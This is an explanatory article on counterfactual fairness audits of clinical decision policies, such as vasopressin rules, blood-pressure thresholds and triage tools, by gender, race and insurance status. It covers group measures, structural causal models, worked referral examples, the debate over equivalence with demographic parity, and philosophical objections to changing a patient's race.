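# Counterfactual fairness audits of clinical decision policies by gender, race and insurance status

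## What does a fairness audit of a clinical decision policy examine?

A clinical decision policy is any rule or practice that turns information about a patient into a decision, such as whether to start a drug or how soon a doctor should see them. Clinicians, software or both can carry it out. A fairness audit examines whether such a policy treats patients differently by race, gender, insurance status or another group characteristic, which auditors call a protected attribute whether or not the law protects it. Most audits compare how often the policy selects members of each group and how often it errs for them. A counterfactual fairness audit examines what would have happened in different circumstances, such as whether a hospital would have admitted a woman it sent home if she had been a man, and whether admission would have helped her. Auditors can't determine either directly from medical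 records, because each patient has one identity and receives one course of treatment.

### Four forms of policy

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as d(x) = Pr(D = 1 | X = x), the probability that a person with known characteristics x receives the positive decision (D = 1). The paper's running example is college admissions, but the same definition applies to medicine. Because d(x) can be anything from 0 to 1, it also covers a hospital whose doctors would disagree about the same patient.

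Doctors often disagree about how to treat septic shock, a severe infection in which blood pressure collapses. They give norepinephrine first and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but no trial has settled when to add it. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians added vasopressin for 31% of 10,217 patients in three sets of US hospital records, ranging from 20% in one set to 47% in another. An auditor can examine this pattern of decisions as a policy, even though nobody wrote it down.

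The same team derived a second policy from records of 3,608 other patients. They used reinforcement learning, in which software searches for the actions that earn the highest reward. The reward here was a weighted mix of survival, blood pressure, organ function and similar measures. Every hour, the resulting rule uses the patient's condition to recommend either starting vasopressin or not starting it. It would have started the drug in 87% of the 10,217 patients. Outside intensive care, *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) derives a rule for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. It compares the rule's estimated value across racial groups, one of which had only 99 patients.

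The most familiar form of clinical decision policy is a risk score with a cut-off. The American Heart Association's *Use of Risk Assessment to Guide Decision-Making for Blood Pressure Management* (2025) sets out the current US rule for stage 1 hypertension (130–139 over 80–89). It recommends drugs if the patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, estimated with the PREVENT equations, is 7.5% or more. Patients below 7.5% first try three to six months of changes in diet and habits, and start drugs if their blood pressure stays high. The cut-off therefore often affects when drug treatment starts more than whether it starts.

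Language models that advise on triage, meaning how urgently someone needs care, are the newest form of clinical decision policy. OpenAI launched one, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes its first independent safety evaluation, published that February. That evaluation, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), tested the tool on written cases under systematically varied conditions. Pulse, a British publication for doctors, reported that the tool under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, and that OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use and that it updates the model continuously. Auditors need to repeat their audits when a policy keeps changing.

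### A prediction is not yet a decision

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) separates the score, which estimates the probability of an outcome, from the decision function applied to it. The simplest decision function is a threshold: treat if the score is at least c. Under the blood pressure guideline, PREVENT supplies the score and c is 7.5%. Raising c to 10% would change a great many prescriptions without changing any predictions.

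A high risk also doesn't necessarily mean a large benefit from treatment, and the American Heart Association warns that PREVENT is not intended to calculate how treatment would change a patient's risk. Patients also don't always get the drugs a guideline recommends. *10 million remain untreated under new BP guideline* (epocrates, 2026) summarises a study which found that over 40% of the US adults who qualify for drugs under the new thresholds were not getting them. Audits of the equations, the guideline and actual prescribing could therefore each reach a different conclusion. When the policy comes from a language model, the auditor may be able to examine only the advice, because there may be no separate risk score.

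### Three group measures

Write A for the protected attribute, S for the score, D for the decision and Y for the outcome the score predicts. Demographic parity holds when the policy selects the same share of each group, whatever happens to the patients later:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

Equalized odds holds when patients with the same outcome have the same chance of selection in each group. That means equal true positive rates (Y = 1) and equal false positive rates (Y = 0):

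P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Calibration concerns the score alone. It holds when, among patients with a score of 0.6, 60% go on to have the outcome, and likewise for every other score and in every group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

*Algorithmic fairness in computational medicine* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) illustrates these measures with a hospital alert for sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to infection. The paper describes demographic parity as both groups having "developed sepsis at equal rates". This is a mistake, because its formula equalizes the rates of alerts, and sepsis itself may be more common in one group. The figures below are invented for an alert of this kind, which gives each patient a score of 0.6 or 0.1 and sounds at 0.6.

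| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score 0.6 (alert): patients, of whom septic | 400, 240 (60%) | 200, 120 (60%) |
| Score 0.1 (no alert): patients, of whom septic | 600, 60 (10%) | 800, 80 (10%) |
| Share alerted | 40% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 240 of 300 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False positive rate | 160 of 700 (23%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the alert fails demographic parity and equalized odds. To catch 80% of the septic patients in Group 2, the hospital would also have to alert for half of the patients there who scored 0.1, raising that group's false positive rate from 10% to 55%. Mitchell and colleagues review the general results behind this conflict. A score that is calibrated in each group can have the same average across groups, both among people with the outcome and among those without it,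 only if the outcome is equally common in the groups or the prediction is perfect.

Most studies of clinical AI fairness use group measures. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 272 papers and found that 248 used them, though only nine assessed calibration. Five used counterfactual measures. Recent group audits examine smaller groups. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026), on the prediction of deaths in a large hospital database, reports results for each combination of ethnicity, gender and insurance with at least five deaths.

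### Why a gap does not show its cause

Several causes could produce the same figures in the table, and they call for different responses. If Group 1 is older, no remedy would be needed. If its members lack insurance, put off going to hospital and arrive sicker, the remedy would be earlier access to care. If doctors test them for infection more readily, so that more of their sepsis is recorded, the remedy would be better measurement.

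Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, prove more generally that the best possible predictor, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, is not guaranteed to perform equally across groups on every measure. This holds when the groups differ in their risk factors but the link from risk factors to outcome is the same, as in the table, and when the link itself differs. It also holds when the illness is more common in one group but presents the same way in both, and when it is equally common but presents differently. A performance gap can therefore appear even with unlimited, representative data and a faultless model.

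They also propose comparing groups after reweighting the data so that a chosen variable has the same distribution in each. In the table, if an auditor weights Group 2 so that 40% of its patients score 0.6, its true positive rate rises to 80% and its false positive rate to 23%, and the gap disappears. The gap therefore comes from the larger number of high-risk patients in Group 1, though the check doesn't explain why there are more of them. Pfohl and colleagues caution that a badly fitted model can pass the same check. If selection has distorted the records, the check may be invalid unless the auditor makes assumptions about how the selection worked.

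*KAISEN* (2026) presents a procedure for auditing clinical risk models across fifteen attributes, including insurance, income and housing, and states that its design cannot establish causal effects.

### Causal graphs and potential outcomes

To ask about causes, researchers begin with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to whatever it directly affects. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Causal Fairness Field Guide*, explain the vocabulary with three variables: the severity of an illness, its treatment and the patient's survival. Septic shock fits the pattern. Severity affects survival, and it also affects treatment, because doctors tend to keep vasopressin for the sickest. In the data of Kalimouttou and colleagues, the median organ failure score was 6 when shock began and 9 when clinicians started the drug. The graph then has three arrows:

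severity → vasopressin, severity → survival, vasopressin → survival

A variable's role in an audit depends on what the auditor wants to know. If the question is whether vasopressin saves lives, severity of illness is a confounder, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Patients on vasopressin may die more often simply because they were sicker, so a fair comparison has to be between patients who were similarly sick. If the question is how severity affects survival, vasopressin is a mediator, a variable through which severity has part of its effect. Holding vasopressin fixed would remove that part from the estimate.

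If uninsured patients delay going to hospital and arrive sicker, severity is a mediator between insurance, the protected attribute, and the decision to give vasopressin. Adjusting for severity removes the part of insurance's effect that passes through it. An auditor who does this may report that insurance makes no difference, when the adjusted figure shows only that it makes no difference among equally sick patients.

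Mitchell and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path between race and a decision: direct paths, indirect paths that pass through mediators, and back-door paths. A back-door path runs through a factor that shares a history with race, such as the family's economic position when the patient was born, and it produces an association that is not an effect of race. Causal definitions of fairness exclude back-door paths, whereas definitions of health disparities include them, so the two can give different results for the same hospital.

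Potential outcomes are a second notation for the same subject. For each patient, let Y(1) be the outcome with vasopressin and Y(0) the outcome without it. The drug's effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). The records contain Y(1) for patients who received the drug and Y(0) for the rest.

### Changing the patient and changing the treatment

The word "counterfactual" has two meanings in this literature. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as what would have happened under a different decision. Xu and colleagues apply it to a patient whose ethnic group is changed from Black to white. Nilforoshan and colleagues classify causal definitions of fairness by which kind of counterfactual they use. An attribute counterfactual is the decision a patient would have received if, for example, their race or gender were different. Counterfactual fairness, in its formal sense, requires that decision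 to match the actual one. A treatment counterfactual is the outcome a patient would have had if the clinician had acted differently. Principal fairness, for example, compares how often a policy treats patients in different groups who would respond alike.

A policy can satisfy one kind of criterion and fail the other. For example, a rule might give a drug to everyone with a certain symptom that is equally common in men and women and not influenced by sex. Changing a patient's sex would then never change the decision. But if the symptom identifies the men who would benefit and is unrelated to benefit in women, nearly all the men who need the drug will get it, while many of the women who need it will not. The reverse can also happen. PREVENT has separate equations for men and women, so sex affects its output by design, and treating both accurately may require this. It has no race input, but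 race can still affect inputs such as blood pressure, diabetes and the optional deprivation index based on zip code.

A policy can pass both kinds of test and still be a poor one. Nilforoshan and colleagues note that a lottery that selects everyone with the same probability satisfies most of the causal definitions they review, from both families.

Kalimouttou and colleagues checked their vasopressin rule for fairness and found no significant differences in its recommendations by sex, race or age. They did not report a check by insurance status. Their check compared groups, which is close to testing for demographic parity, and does not answer either counterfactual question.

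### What identification means

No one can observe both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same patient in the same illness, or observe the same patient as both Black and white. A larger database does not help, because each added patient is also observed under only one condition. Researchers can sometimes recover an average over many patients, and the theory of identification covers when this is possible. A causal quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would be enough to compute it.

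A randomized trial identifies the average effect of a drug because it assigns the drug by chance, but it does not identify how many patients the drug saves or kills. Suppose 60% of patients survive with the drug and 40% without it. The drug could be saving 20% of patients and harming no one, or it could be saving 60% and killing 40%. Both are consistent with the result, and a larger trial would not show which is true.

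Hospital records require more assumptions. If doctors' choices depended only on recorded variables X, apart from chance, an analyst can compare treated and untreated patients at each value of X and average the results over the population:

E[Y(1)] = Σₓ P(X = x) · E[Y | D = 1, X = x]

The formula fails if something unrecorded influenced both treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues name the source of the infection as one such factor missing from their data. The formula also fails wherever doctors always made the same choice, because the records then contain no comparable patients who were treated differently.

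Attribute counterfactuals are even harder, because no trial can randomly assign race. When the policy is software, an auditor can change the race field in a record, resubmit it and compare the outputs. This test shows the direct effect of the race field, but it leaves every other entry unchanged, including those that race may have shaped. To include these indirect effects, the auditor needs to know what those entries would have been if the patient's race were different. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the values under a given race can be observed only for people of that race. To estimate the rest, the auditor must assume that people of different races with the same recorded background would, on average, have had the same education, health and access to care if their race had been the same.

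## What does counterfactual fairness require, and how is it computed?

Counterfactual fairness requires a policy to make the same decision for a patient as it would have made if the patient had belonged to another group and everything affected by group membership had changed accordingly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) introduced the criterion with examples from car insurance, policing and law school admissions, and other researchers later applied it to medicine. To compute it, an auditor needs a structural causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each variable depends on its causes. Choosing the equations is most of the difficulty, because many sets fit the same records but give different results for what would have happened to a patient. The definition also assumes that it makes sense to imagine the same patient with a different race, which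 some scholars dispute.

### The definition and its three steps

A structural causal model has observed variables, background variables and equations. The observed variables are the protected attribute A and the rest of the record, X. The background variables U are unrecorded factors that nothing in the record causes, such as a patient's constitution. Each observed variable has an equation that gives its value from its direct causes and U, so U and the equations together determine the whole record.

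Let Ŷ be the policy's output, which may be a score or a decision. The policy is counterfactually fair if, for every patient with record x and attribute value a,

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every output y and every other value a′ that the attribute can take. The expression A←a′ means that the auditor sets the attribute to a′ and recalculates everything it influences. The left side is therefore the policy's output for the patient as they are, and the right side is its output for the counterfactual patient. Both sides condition on the actual record, because that record is the evidence about this patient's background factors.

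Kusner and colleagues compute the right side in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the background factors U from the patient's actual record.
2. Action: replace the equation for the attribute with the new value, A = a′.
3. Prediction: keep U as it was, recompute every variable downstream of the attribute, and apply the policy to the result.

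### A worked example

Suppose a health system refers patients to a care program if they had at least five clinic visits last year. Patients in one group (A = 1) have poorer access to clinics than the rest (A = 0), and the true equation is

Visits = 6 − 2A + U

Here U is a whole number that stands for the patient's need for care and anything else that affects visits. Belonging to group 1 reduces every patient's visits by two a year.

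A patient in group 1 had 4 visits, so the policy does not refer them. In the abduction step, the auditor solves 4 = 6 − 2 + U and finds that U = 0. In the action step, the auditor sets A to 0. In the prediction step, the equation gives 6 − 0 + 0 = 6 visits. The policy refers the counterfactual patient but not the actual one, so it is not counterfactually fair.

To see how many patients this affects, suppose that U takes the values −2 to 2 equally often in both groups.

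| U | Visits if A = 0 | Decision | Visits if A = 1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | no | 2 | no |
| −1 | 5 | refer | 3 | no |
| 0 | 6 | refer | 4 | no |
| 1 | 7 | refer | 5 | refer |
| 2 | 8 | refer | 6 | refer |

Group membership determines the decision for everyone whose U is −1 or 0, which is 40% of each group. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) summarize such results with switch rates. The positive switch rate is the share of negative decisions that become positive for the counterfactual patient, which is two out of three (67%) in group 1. The negative switch rate is the share of positive decisions that become negative, which is two out of four (50%) in group 0.

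The example is easy because U can be determined exactly from the record, and the equations then give a single record for the counterfactual patient. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) makes two main assumptions, that U can be determined exactly in this way and that U is independent of the attribute. The definition compares probabilities because a record often contains too little information to determine U. Suppose the record of a patient in group 1 showed only "fewer than five visits". U could then be −2, −1 or 0 with equal probability, and the counterfactual patient would have 4, 5 or 6 visits. The policy would certainly refuse the actual patient and would refer the counterfactual one with probability two thirds.

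### Changing only the recorded attribute

In the simpler single-field test, the auditor changes A from 1 to 0 in the record, leaves the 4 visits unchanged and runs the policy again. The decision stays the same for every patient because the policy never reads A. The policy therefore passes this test, even though it violates counterfactual fairness for 40% of patients.

The altered record also describes a different sort of person. A patient in group 0 with 4 visits has U = −2, whereas the patient under audit has U = 0 and so probably needs more care. Kusner and colleagues note in an appendix that people who differ in A but have the same X usually differ in U as well, so comparing them means comparing different individuals.

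A counterfactually fair policy can fail the single-field test. The health system could refer patients in group 0 with at least 5 visits and patients in group 1 with at least 3. This rule is counterfactually fair because it refers everyone with U of −1 or more. It refers the patient in group 1 with 4 visits, and it would also refer that patient's counterfactual with 6. But if an auditor changes only the recorded group, the patient is in group 0 with 4 visits and is not referred. The two tests disagree on both versions of the policy.

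Kusner and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with car insurance. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by color alone overcharges them, even though it never uses race. If the relationships are linear, an ordinary regression on both color and race does better, because it subtracts the part of color preference that race explains and leaves only aggressiveness. Adding race does not always help, because if race also affected the accident rate, the same regression would include that effect in the price.

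Some authors call the single-field test "counterfactual fairness". The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) describes the criterion as altering a person's demographic information while "other attributes remain constant". Audits that change a name or a word in a patient case and give both versions to a language model are also single-field tests.

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, applied the term "counterfactual fairness" to a hospital model. They used records of 173,856 visits to the emergency department of one US trauma center by adults rated 3 on a five-level urgency scale. Their model combines many small decision trees to predict whether a patient will wait 30 minutes or longer. It missed 18% of the long waits among women and 24% among men. It missed 15% among Hispanic patients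 and 24% among both white and Black patients, and 17% among uninsured patients and 23% among insured patients. The groups with fewer missed waits also had more false alarms. For example, among patients seen in under 30 minutes, the model wrongly predicted a long wait for 38% of Hispanic patients and 25% of white patients.

Wang and colleagues cited the definition of Kusner and colleagues for their individual-level analysis, but they only reclassified women as men, Black and Hispanic patients as white, and uninsured patients as insured, leaving every other input unchanged. They write that the share of missed long waits improved, but in their table it is 21% overall both before the changes and after each one.

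This is weak evidence about counterfactual fairness. The model also uses the patient's language, whether they came by ambulance and whether they have a primary care doctor. Insurance could easily affect whether someone has a regular doctor, and the test leaves any such effect in place. Even for a single-field test, an overall error rate is a poor summary because it can stay the same while many individual predictions change in opposite directions. Switch rates would have measured how many changed. The records also contain only actual waits, so the team could not check the altered predictions against counterfactual waits.

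### Where the equations come from

The equation was given in the visits example, but in practice the auditor has to supply it. Kusner and colleagues describe three ways to proceed, each with stronger assumptions than the one before. The first is to build the policy only from variables that the attribute does not influence, directly or indirectly. Any such policy is counterfactually fair, and its designer needs to know only which variables the attribute influences. However, few variables, if any, may qualify, because group membership can influence the diagnoses, prescriptions and number of tests in a medical record.

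The next option is to assume that an unobserved factor affects several entries in the record, and to estimate it. The team tried this on data from 21,790 US law students to predict their first-year grades. They assumed that a student's "knowledge", race and sex all affect college grades, entrance test scores and first-year grades, and that knowledge is independent of race and sex. They then estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year grades from that alone.

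The strongest assumption is that each variable equals an amount determined by the attribute plus a remainder specific to the person. The team predicted each student's college grades and test score from race and sex, subtracted the predictions from the actual values, and used the remainders. In the visits example, this calculation recovers U exactly.

Both methods were less accurate than a model that used every variable. The typical error was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the remainders, against 0.873 for the full model. A model that left out race and sex had an error of 0.894, but it was still unfair by the criterion because race influenced the test scores and grades it used. The team checked this with counterfactual students generated from its own knowledge model. The predictions of the two ordinary models shifted when race changed but hardly moved when sex changed, because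 the knowledge model had found only a weak link between sex and the scores. A different causal model could have given a different result, and the team acknowledges that the experiment assumes its causal model is correct.

More data will not remove this dependence. Kusner and colleagues warn that structural equations are "in general unfalsifiable", because infinitely many sets of them imply the same observations, and even the same experimental results. Researchers can rule out some sets, such as those that predict a correlation the data don't contain, but Kusner and colleagues advise treating the remaining ones as conjecture.

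Even the causal graph, which shows only which variables influence which, is usually uncertain. Ten variables can form more than 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs. Valério and colleagues therefore use software to infer many plausible graphs from resampled data, repeat the audit with each and report how far the results vary. In one test, they generated 1,000 artificial records with a protected attribute and two other variables. When they gave the software no background knowledge, the counterfactual scores of a simple classifier varied considerably from graph to graph, with an average variance of 0.0126. When they specified that the attribute comes before the other variables, the average variance fell to 0.0006.

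Adding the assumption that the attribute has no direct effect on one variable lowered the variance further, to 0.0001, and also further lowered the share of decisions that switched. If that assumption were wrong, an auditor would get a very stable result that understated the unfairness. The method measures how much the graphs disagree under the assumptions, so it cannot detect a mistake that all the graphs share.

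*KAISEN* does not apply the full criterion because the causal graph behind health records is rarely known. Instead, it uses artificial data in which the columns that carry information about the group are known, and shifts those columns toward the average of a reference group. Other audits, such as *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025), compute the limits of the range of answers that the data allow.

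### When the attribute affects the outcome

If a protected attribute influences the outcome, even a perfect prediction violates counterfactual fairness, because changing the attribute would change the outcome and therefore the prediction. Kusner and colleagues accept this. They argue that if discrimination by employers makes a loan applicant more likely to default, a lender should not pass that disadvantage on. But a patient whose sex raises their risk of a disease may be worse off if their doctor's risk score doesn't account for it.

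Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, proposed a weaker criterion for this reason. They call it individual equalized counterfactual odds. It compares a patient with their counterfactual only if both have the same outcome:

P(Ŷ(A←a, U) | X = x, A = a, Y(A←a) = y) = P(Ŷ(A←a′, U) | X = x, A = a, Y(A←a′) = y)

Y(A←a′) is the outcome the patient would have had in the other group. Suppose a woman stays in hospital nine days, and the causal model implies that as a man she would have stayed eight. Both stays are long by a seven-day standard, so a fair predictor must give both versions of her the same risk of a long stay. If she would have stayed only four days as a man, the criterion allows the predictions to differ. The criterion is an individual version of equalized odds, and a perfect predictor satisfies it.

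The exemption also has a drawback, because it applies whether the attribute changes the outcome through biology or through worse treatment. If a hospital discharges patients of one group too late, some of them will have long stays that they would not have had if they belonged to another group. The comparison excludes these patients, although they are among those the hospital has treated worst.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the criterion on the records of 129,633 adults admitted to Stanford's hospital system from 2010 onward. The models used data recorded by midnight after admission to predict whether a patient would die in hospital (2.3% did) or stay at least seven days (20.1% did). The inputs were about 368,000 yes-or-no entries for past diagnoses, prescriptions, test orders and similar records. The team ran separate experiments for race, gender and age.

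No one could write down equations for so many variables, so the team trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks, to use in their place. An encoder turns each patient's record into a probability distribution over a short list of numbers, which serve as U, and a decoder reconstructs the record from those numbers and the patient's race. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In the Stanford version, it also pushes the numbers to have the same distribution in every racial group, so that information about race has to come from the race input.

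The three steps then work as in the visits example. The encoder infers the numbers from the actual record, the analyst changes the race, and the decoder produces a counterfactual record and outcome. The team trained its prediction models on real and generated patients together. It penalized a model for predicting different risks for a patient and a counterfactual with the same outcome, and tried several penalty strengths.

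Without the penalty, the predicted risk of a long stay fell, on average, when a Black patient's race was changed to any other group, and rose when another patient's race was changed to Black. The penalty greatly reduced these differences. The team measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome above one who does not. For long stays, AUC was 0.851 in an ordinary model and about 0.84 in the models trained for fairness by race. For deaths, it fell from 0.893 to 0.80 with a strong penalty. It was already down to 0.859 with the penalty set to zero, so the penalty did not cause all of the loss. Training on generated patients, or removing race from the inputs, probably explains the rest.

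The team warns against reading too much into its results, including the encouragingly small loss for long stays. The autoencoder learned to reproduce the records, and a model can do that while being wrong about what would have happened had a patient been of another race. The team does not guarantee that the autoencoder recovers the true causal effects. They state that the fairness result has a definite meaning only within the learned model, and that a predictor that passes their test may still be unfair.

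*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) uses a narrower counterfactual. If doctors test for a disease less readily in one group, patients in that group are diagnosed later, and a model trained on their records would underestimate their risk. The paper's target is the probability that a patient would have been diagnosed if the health system had made testing decisions as it does for the reference group. This removes only the effect of the difference in testing and keeps real differences in risk, whatever their source. According to the paper, even this intervention is not necessarily well defined, but an auditor only has to imagine doctors behaving differently, rather than the patient living a different life.

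### Is it the same as demographic parity?

The repaired referral rule, with cut-offs of 5 and 3 visits, refers 80% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity as well as counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the two criteria are basically equivalent. If they were right, auditors could compare selection rates without needing a causal model.

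They first show that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that the background factors are independent of the attribute, as in the visits example. Once the background factors are fixed, group membership makes no difference to a counterfactually fair policy's output. Since those factors have the same distribution in every group, the output does too. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same result for models without confounding and concludes that, within such models, an auditor who finds unequal selection rates can reject counterfactual fairness without knowing the equations.

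The dispute is over the converse, whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and treat its output as the estimate of the background factor. A second predictor returns that factor unchanged. Changing the attribute cannot affect the factor, so the second predictor is counterfactually fair, and its outputs are identical to those of the first. They acknowledge that this works because they are free to choose the causal model.

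Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, rejected the argument in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He objects that a predictor's output is a mathematical construct, and that labeling it a background factor does not make it a cause of anything in the patient's life. Whether a policy is counterfactually fair depends on how the patient's record actually came about, and the policy's designer cannot settle that by choosing a convenient model.

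Silva supports this with a counterexample that uses normal distributions, and the same argument applies to the visits example. The equation Visits = 6 − 2A + U assumes that a patient has the same U in either group. Suppose instead that each patient has two unrelated background factors, one that would determine their visits in group 0 and another in group 1. Each group's visits have the same distribution as before, so the records look the same. The repaired rule still refers 80% of both groups, so it satisfies demographic parity. But a patient in group 1 with 4 visits, whom the rule refers, could have had anything from 4 to 8 visits in group 0 and would have had only an 80% chance of referral there, so the rule fails counterfactual fairness.

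No experiment could tell the two versions apart, because nobody can observe the same patient in both groups. The truth could easily lie between them, with some patients losing more visits than others through poor access. The second version may seem far-fetched, since a sickly patient would presumably need more care in either group. Silva accepts that the two criteria can coincide if one assumes a single shared background factor, but the agreement then comes from that assumption. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, question the usual practice of making the actual and counterfactual worlds as similar as possible by definition. Their mathematical framework lets the analyst decide how much information the two worlds share, from none to all.

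Even with a shared U, equal selection rates can hide unfairness to individuals. Suppose the health system referred the 80% of group 0 with the highest U and the 80% of group 1 with the lowest. The rates would match, but the neediest patients in group 1 would miss a referral they would have received in group 0. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a university admits equal proportions of men and women but chooses only women who faced few barriers. In the causal model used in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), counterfactual fairness requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group at each value of the background factor, whereas demographic parity requires only that the groups' overall distributions match.

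Rosenblatt and Witter also ran experiments on the law school data. The knowledge model produced similar predictions across groups. The model built on personal remainders did not, although it should have if its assumptions were true. Silva replies that a badly specified causal model is not evidence against the definition. The experiments do show that a method described as fair can easily rest on equations that the data contradict. Rosenblatt and Witter also found that the causal methods reordered students within the same group, which they consider a flaw. Silva finds this unsurprising, since even an ordinary regression produces a ranking of these students that matches their real grades poorly.

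Silva is right on the central question, because the proof of equivalence needs a causal model constructed specifically for it. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), a thesis, nonetheless repeats the claim of equivalence as established and gives it as a reason to reject counterfactual fairness.

Counterfactual fairness does not always imply demographic parity, which matters for hospital data. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, 2022) shows that the implication can fail when selection into the data depends on both the attribute and the background factors. Suppose the health system's register includes only patients with at least 4 visits. The register then contains patients at all five levels of U from group 0, but only patients with U of 0 or more from group 1. The repaired rule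 refers 80% of the registered patients in group 0 and 100% of those in group 1. The rule is still counterfactually fair, so an auditor would be wrong to reject it because of the unequal rates.

An analyst can make the opposite mistake by fitting a causal model to the register as though it covered the whole population. If the model assumes that U is independent of the attribute, any policy it counts as counterfactually fair will have equal selection rates on the register. Fawkes and colleagues argue that in many settings such a policy achieves only these equal rates and has no causal guarantee. Hospital records are prone to the same problem because they include only people who sought and obtained care.

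## Does it make sense to ask how a patient of another race or sex would have been treated?

Some statisticians, legal scholars and philosophers doubt that an auditor can meaningfully change a patient's race in a hypothetical case, because nobody can say what the same patient would then be like. Their objection is strong when the question is how the patient's whole life would have differed, but much weaker when the question is only how a clinician or program would respond to a different patient or record. Sex raises a further problem because biological differences sometimes make a different decision correct.

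### The manipulation objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, traces the objection to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland, whose slogan was "No causation without manipulation". Applied to a patient, the argument runs as follows:

1. A causal claim makes sense only if someone could, at least in principle, intervene to change the cause.
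2. No intervention could change a patient's race and leave the same patient.
3. So the question of how this patient would have fared with a different race has no definite answer.

The second premise is plausible because of timing. A drug trial changes one thing at a known moment and leaves everything before it the same. A person's race is there from birth, so nearly everything in a medical record comes later and may depend on it. Kohler-Hausmann compares this with asking how many people would have ridden the Washington metro if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. Her inauguration would have required a different election and perhaps a different campaign, so nobody could change only the inauguration. Similarly, for a 60-year-old Black patient to arrive at the emergency department as a white patient, they would need a different history of schools, jobs and doctors, and with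 that history they might not have come at all.

The first premise is too strict if it demands an experiment that someone could carry out. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, yet it is clear what such an experiment would look like. The economist James Heckman, whom Kohler-Hausmann cites, accused Holland of confusing a problem of measurement with a problem of definition. Epidemiologists also disagree among themselves. According to *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, some want every observational study to specify the ideal randomized trial it stands in for, which seems to rule out race as a cause, while others accept causal claims about race without any such trial.

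Weinberger keeps a weaker requirement, which seems right. We must be able to describe the cause varying without all the patient's other properties varying too. Otherwise we couldn't distinguish a group that affects an outcome from one that merely predicts it.

On the second premise, Weinberger argues that the altered patient need not be the same person, as long as race can vary independently. Often the difficulty is that too many interventions are possible. One philosopher imagined changing a future child's race by editing the genes of the fetus. Even if that made sense, it would reveal little about why an employer rejected a job applicant last week, because someone who had lived a whole life as another race might never have applied. Other interventions would change a person's appearance, the beliefs of the people they meet or the society they live in. These are different experiments and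 could easily have different results. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its third step, namely that the question has no definite answer until the auditor specifies the change.

### What an auditor has to decide

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, argue that auditors usually leave these decisions unstated. Their example is the sentence "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." The two main ways philosophers judge whether such a sentence is true are to look at the possible worlds most similar to ours in which Nora is not Latina, or to change her ethnicity in a causal model. Both require choosing what stays the same, and that choice can change whether the sentence is true.

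They list ten questions for an auditor to answer first. These include what the auditor takes race to be, whom they consulted about it, what makes two worlds similar, what is left out when race becomes a variable in a model, and whether the chosen view of race could do harm. A hospital auditor, for example, has to decide whether the white counterpart of a Black patient lives in the same neighborhood. A white patient who lives there may be unusual, but if the counterpart lives elsewhere, the audit includes the effects of that difference.

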